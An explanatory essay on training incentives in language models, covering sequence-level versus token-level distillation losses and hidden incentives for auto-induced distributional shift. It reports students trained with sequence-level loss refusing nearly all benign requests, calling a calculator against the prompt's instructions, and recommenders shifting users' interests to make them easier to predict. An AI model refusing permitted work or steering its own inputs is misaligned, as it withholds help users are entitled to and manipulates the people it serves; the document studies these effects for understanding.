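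If D is reverse KL, the two losses are equal for every student because, by the chain rule, the divergence between whole texts is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the texts the student writes. Only the gradients differ. Raising the probability of a token changes both the mismatch at that position and how often the student reaches whatever follows. The token-level gradient includes only the first effect, while the sequence-level gradient includes both. The sequence-level case is the exception Oesterheld noted in his toy model, where the first answer becomes an input for the second with no stop-gradient.

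The sequence-level update for a sampled token depends on the sum of the student-to-teacher log-ratios at that position and all later ones. The token-level update uses only the log-ratio at that position.

### A teacher adjusted for later mismatch

Strauss and colleagues prove that the sequence-level gradient at any position is the same as a token-level reverse-KL gradient with a different teacher. The adjusted teacher gives a token v the probability

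p̄(v) = p(v) × exp(−D(v)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

where D(v) now stands for the reverse KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after v. It measures how much the two models would disagree over the rest of the text, on average, if the student wrote v. The adjustment favours tokens after which the student already agrees with the teacher, and Strauss and colleagues call it the future agreement bias.

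Suppose that the teacher has learned the two-token language perfectly, and that the student matches it after A but always writes w after B. The mismatch after A is zero. After B, the student gives w a probability of 1 and the teacher gives it ¼, so the mismatch is ln 4. The adjusted teacher's weights are then

A: 0.4 × exp(0) = 0.4

B: 0.6 × exp(−ln 4) = 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15

and the probability of A becomes 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.727. Training pulls the student towards this value even if it started at the correct 0.4.

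A student that opens with A 40 percent of the time has a sequence-level loss of 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83 nats, all of it from the bad continuation of B. Raising the probability of A to 0.727 lowers this loss to 0.60 nats, because the student reaches that continuation less often. But its loss on the first token of real texts rises from 0.97 to 1.31 bits. Under the token-level loss, the best probability for A is 0.4 however badly the student handles what comes next.

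The pull weakens as the student learns to continue from B. The table shows the adjusted teacher's probability for A when the student gives w more than its share and divides the rest equally among x, y and z.

| Student's probability of w after B | Mismatch after B (nats) | Target probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
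| 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |

Once the student matches the teacher after both letters, the adjusted teacher equals the real one. The sequence-level loss therefore has the right minimum, and a student with enough capacity and training would reach it. A student too small to learn the four continuations would keep the bias permanently, as it would under feature matching.

The bias also affects the order in which the student learns. As long as the mismatch differs between A and B, the first-token probabilities keep changing, even if they start out correct. They can settle only after the second-token predictions have settled, so a sequence-level student tends to learn a text from the end backwards. A student that samples B less often also gets less training on how to continue from it, which prolongs the bias.

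### A tree that becomes harder to learn

Strauss and colleagues prove that this delay can be very long, using a task that, unlike the star graph, involves no difficult search. The student starts at the root of a binary tree and writes L letters, where A means the left branch and B the right. Only the path A, A, …, A is correct. The teacher chooses A with probability 1 − e⁻ᴸ at the root and throughout the left half of the tree. In the right half, which it almost never enters, it chooses A or B with equal probability. The untrained student chooses A or B with equal probability everywhere.

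The student therefore matches the teacher exactly after a wrong first step, because both are random from then on. After a correct first step, they differ at every remaining position. For L = 10, the formula gives a mismatch of about 39 nats after A and zero after B. The real teacher makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B to be the first letter, whereas the adjusted teacher makes B about three trillion times as likely as A.

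According to the theorem, a single sequence-level update is enough to give the wrong first letter nearly all the probability. Finding the correct path after that takes time that grows at least exponentially with L². A token-level student never lowers the probability of the correct first letter, and it learns the whole path in a number of updates that grows no faster than L × ln L. This holds for all three divergences.

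Recovery is slow because the size of the update at each position depends on how often the student reaches it. A student that almost never writes A first gets almost no training in the left half of the tree, so the mismatch that drives it away from A hardly shrinks.

The theorem assumes a student with separate adjustable scores for every possible beginning of a text. A transformer uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one part of the tree can change its predictions in another. Strauss and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer with about 39,000 parameters on a tree of depth 15. Early in training, the sequence-level objective again gave nearly all the probability to the wrong first letter. The transformer corrected this mistake only after it had matched the teacher at later positions. With token-level training, it quickly reached the teacher's success rate. The experiment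 confirms the direction of the bias and the backward order of learning. It does not show an exponential delay in real networks, because this one recovered and its teacher had a higher error rate than the theorem assumes.

### Refusing harmless requests

In a chat model, a student can match its teacher more easily on a refusal than on a helpful answer, because a refusal is short and takes a standard form, while a helpful answer can run to hundreds of tokens, with many ways to continue at each one. Small differences per token add up over a long answer. Suppose the student and teacher differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token over a helpful answer of 300 tokens, and not at all over a refusal. The total mismatch over the helpful answer is then 3 nats, which multiplies the weight of starting one by about 0.05. If the teacher refuses 17.5 percent of the time, the adjusted teacher refuses 81 percent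 of the time.

Strauss and colleagues tested this with about 6,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests and benign ones, some of them worded to look suspicious. Each prompt told the model to refuse if it considered the request unsafe. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher Qwen3-8B, and another language model judged which responses were refusals. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the benign requests. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all requests, both benign and harmful. The share of prompts it handled correctly fell, but it would have looked safer on a test with only harmful requests.

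All three token-level losses moved the student towards the teacher's behaviour instead. The student refused fewer benign requests and more harmful ones than before, and handled more prompts correctly overall.

The result also held with Gemma-3 models of 4 and 27 billion parameters. The teacher refused 12 percent of benign requests, and the sequence-level student again refused nearly all of them. Strauss and colleagues had to change the prompt for this pair because, with the original wording, the untrained student refused only 10 percent and the teacher 32 percent, so a student that imitated the teacher correctly would also have refused more often.

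Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning first delayed the effect slightly but did not prevent it. In one example, the student was asked about the best way to exterminate computer viruses. It reasoned that the question was safe to answer, but then refused. Later in training, the reasoning often became empty. The same bias could explain this, because an empty passage leaves nothing to disagree about, but the researchers did not test that explanation separately.

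These experiments are the clearest evidence so far of a training objective that makes a language model choose an opening for its effect on later tokens. The teacher mostly answered, so the student did not learn to refuse by copying it. In expectation, sequence-level reverse KL differs from token-level reverse KL only in that it also credits each token for what follows. The sequence-level update is also noisier, because it sums log-ratios over up to 1,024 tokens. Noise alone would not obviously produce refusals in every run, but it may have made the bias toward refusing harder to correct. Training lasted 376 steps, so the experiments do not show whether the student would eventually have returned to the teacher's refusal rate, as the loss's minimum implies.

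The same mechanism could explain Gu and colleagues' older observation that sequence-level distillation sometimes produces repetitive or very short texts. Once a text has repeated itself several times, most language models assign high probability to further repetition, and once a text has ended, there are no more tokens on which the student and teacher can differ.

### When the bias helps

Favouring openings that the student can complete well sometimes helps. Strauss and colleagues changed the tree task so that every path beginning with B was also correct. The teacher still favoured the single path through A, but sequence-level training now reached a high success rate after one update because it immediately moved the student to B. Token-level training kept training the student to imitate the path through A, which took longer. The advantage is temporary, since the sequence-level loss is still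 lowest when the student matches the teacher. As the student shifts back towards A, it may fail more often until it has learned the rest of that path.

They found a similar benefit on arithmetic problems. The prompt let the models calculate directly or call a calculator, but said to use the calculator only when direct calculation risked an error. The Qwen3-8B teacher called it in 7.2 percent of its answers. After sequence-level training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student called it for nearly every problem and got nearly all the answers right, more than the teacher did. Token-level students, like the teacher, called it less often, and they were considerably less accurate than the sequence-level student. With the Gemma-3 pair, the teacher called the calculator in only 1.4 percent of its answers, but the sequence-level student called it for most problems.

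Calculator calls and refusals are both short, and once begun, their remaining tokens are easy to predict. The loss rewarded both for this reason, and whether the outcome was good depended only on the task. Even the calculator calls went against part of the prompt, which asked for direct solutions where possible. The bias helps when a problem has several acceptable solutions and one of them begins in a way that the student can continue correctly and as the teacher would.

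Sequence-level training can also be better when the student cannot copy the teacher. Strauss and colleagues cite a proof by Agrawal and colleagues that, in a simple two-step task, token-level distillation can then settle on a worse solution. In the two-token language, a student that can write only w after B produces B w 60 percent of the time under token-level training. Sequence-level training reduces this to 27 percent, closer to the 15 percent in the teacher's texts, but makes A too common.

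### Favouring familiar tokens

Token-level training can also have a bias that looks similar but does not depend on a token's consequences. Under forward KL, the update to a token's logit is proportional to the difference between the teacher's probability and the student's. Under reverse KL, the update is multiplied by the student's probability, so the logits of tokens the student rarely writes hardly change.

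Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the student gives the first 0.001 and the second 0.999. The gradient on the first token's logit has magnitude 0.499 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL. Strauss and colleagues prove that, for a student with separate scores for each context, forward KL raises the probability of such a token exponentially faster than reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon and the sequence-level loss have the same weakness as reverse KL.

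The difference matters when the student has to learn something new. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to complete programs using 96 Python functions released after the model. On functions whose names the student initially assigned very low probability, forward KL quickly brought it to the teacher's success rate, while reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon were much slower. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL worked about as well as forward KL alone.

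On competition mathematics, where the student already had some skill, reverse KL did better than forward KL. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, a 0.6-billion-parameter student solved 51.6 percent of problems when trained with reverse KL and 49.9 percent with forward KL. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the figures were 51.5 and 47.5 percent. Reverse KL mostly strengthened solutions the student could already carry out, while forward KL made it imitate steps it may not have been able to complete.

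The update doesn't depend on what comes after the token in either case. A student trained with token-level reverse KL may keep preferring a familiar word, but training doesn't reward it for choosing a word that leads to easier text. Its earlier choices still affect which contexts it trains on, and therefore which ones a small network learns best. The stop-gradient only keeps training from adjusting those choices to influence which contexts come up.

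This matters for current models because developers mostly use token-level losses. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses per-token reverse KL, computed on the student's own text. A model distilled this way can learn to recover from its own mistakes without any reward for avoiding them in advance.

### Scoring blocks of tokens

Distillation on a model's own output can also teach it to write several tokens at once. The aim is to avoid the mismatched tokens that independent heads produce. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a zookeeper feeds either bamboo to a panda or meat to a lion, and independent heads could wrongly pair the panda with meat.

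Their method starts with two copies of a trained next-token model, a frozen teacher and a student. The student receives the beginning of a text followed by k − 1 mask tokens, and predicts k tokens in a single pass. The researchers form a block from its most probable token at each position. The teacher can then give the block a joint probability by the chain rule, so a block such as "panda meat" gets a low score even if each word is plausible alone.

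If training rewarded the student's whole block by this joint score, the first token would receive credit for the ones after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which the target at each position is the teacher's most probable token given the student's earlier tokens in the block. After "panda", the target for the food is "bamboo", whatever food the student proposed. The target for the animal does not depend on the food. No gradient passes through the student's choice of block or the teacher's scoring, so the loss does not reward the student for picking an animal whose food is easy to guess.

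In the two-token language, the teacher's most likely first token is B, with probability 0.6. The four continuations after B are tied, so suppose the teacher picks w. The student then learns to always write B w, although A x is more than twice as common in the data. Greedy decoding makes the same short-sighted choice, but here training builds it into the weights. The student also loses the variety of the teacher's texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues accept this because a model that writes several tokens at once is more coherent when it predicts each one with certainty.

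The method does require some ordinary foresight. When the student predicts the food word, the animal word is not yet in its input, so it has to work out both together. The targets also come from the student's own blocks. Training on fixed text instead gave worse results, even when the teacher had written that text.

The researchers trained the models on school mathematics problems with random block lengths from 2 to 16. When generating text, the model keeps tokens from the start of each block as long as its confidence in each exceeds a threshold, then starts a new block. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 69.5 percent of GSM8K problems. After training, it solved 66.0 percent when writing one token at a time and 64.1 percent with a 90 percent threshold, which let it produce 3.3 tokens per pass. Training therefore lowered accuracy more than the faster decoding did. A 4-billion-parameter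 Qwen3 model also became about three times as fast, with a 7 percent loss in accuracy. Gains were smaller on open-ended tasks such as summarising news, where there are more ways to continue.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest extending their method so that the student writes a complete text, block by block, and receives a reward for the whole. This could restore the credit for later tokens that their present method leaves out, and with it an incentive to produce text that is easy to write in large blocks.

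### When outputs become later inputs

In distillation, a student's token affects the student's loss within the same text. A deployed model also affects later training, but more slowly, because its outputs influence what people read, write and click on, and some of this becomes training data for the next version. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can change their own inputs in this way. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its audience better or by changing the audience so that it is easier to predict.

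They distinguish between an incentive existing and a learner responding to it. An incentive exists if changing the inputs would improve performance. It is hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

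They designed two very small tests to detect this. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if its prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number will not be random at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's entire variance from the next step's error. A learner that minimizes only the current error should never do this.

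The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action. The table gives its reward.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the learner to value only the present reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

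Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. They often failed with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only its present reward, but the selection step favoured those that happened to have made their own future easier. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

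Looking over a longer period explains only part of the failure, because learners also failed when selection happened after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better situation and get the higher reward. Selection then keeps it, although its present action did not cause that reward. The same correlation can distort Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. With no selection and no weight on future rewards, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. A designer therefore cannot guarantee short-sighted behaviour just by giving future rewards no weight.

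### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so when one learner makes the next step easier, another gets the benefit. In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20 percent.

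They also built a simulated news service in which showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users visit more or less often depending on whether they like what they see. The audience changes whatever the algorithm, so they tested whether selection would make it change more. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests shifted faster and further. Compared with an ordinary recommender of the same accuracy, it caused more change above 60 percent accuracy and less change below that. Context swapping did not work well here, so a remedy that succeeds on the small tests may fail in a more complicated environment.

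### Influence and prediction horizon

Changing a model's prediction horizon neither creates nor removes a loop of this kind. A model that learns to predict the next eight tokens of a fixed text has a longer horizon than a next-token model, but its predictions do not affect those tokens. The learner in the number-prediction test predicts only the current step, yet its predictions change what it has to predict next.

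Pretraining on a fixed collection of text passes no gradient from the next version's data back to the present version's outputs, but the data can still drift. Suppose a model of the two-token language writes at a temperature of 0.5, and the next model trains on an equal mixture of real texts and the first model's texts. The lower temperature reduces the share of A in the first model's texts from 40 to 31 percent, so A makes up about 35 percent of the new training data. If every later generation does the same, A's share settles at 25 percent.

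Each model in this series predicts its training data as accurately as possible, and the drift comes from the temperature setting, not from any model steering. The drift even makes the texts harder to predict, raising the lowest possible loss from 2.17 to 2.31 bits, because B leads to more uncertainty than A. So the fact that a model changed the data is not evidence that training rewarded it for doing so.

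Selection between models could add such a reward. Suppose a developer maintains two model families, each trained and tested on text that includes its own earlier outputs. A's share is 40 percent in the first family and has drifted by chance to 70 percent in the second. The second family's text is easier to predict, with a lowest loss of 1.48 bits, so a developer who compares these losses would keep that family. On real texts, where A's share is still 40 percent, the second model's loss is 2.45 bits and the first's is 2.17. If the developer tested both on the same fixed collection of human text, the first would be chosen instead.
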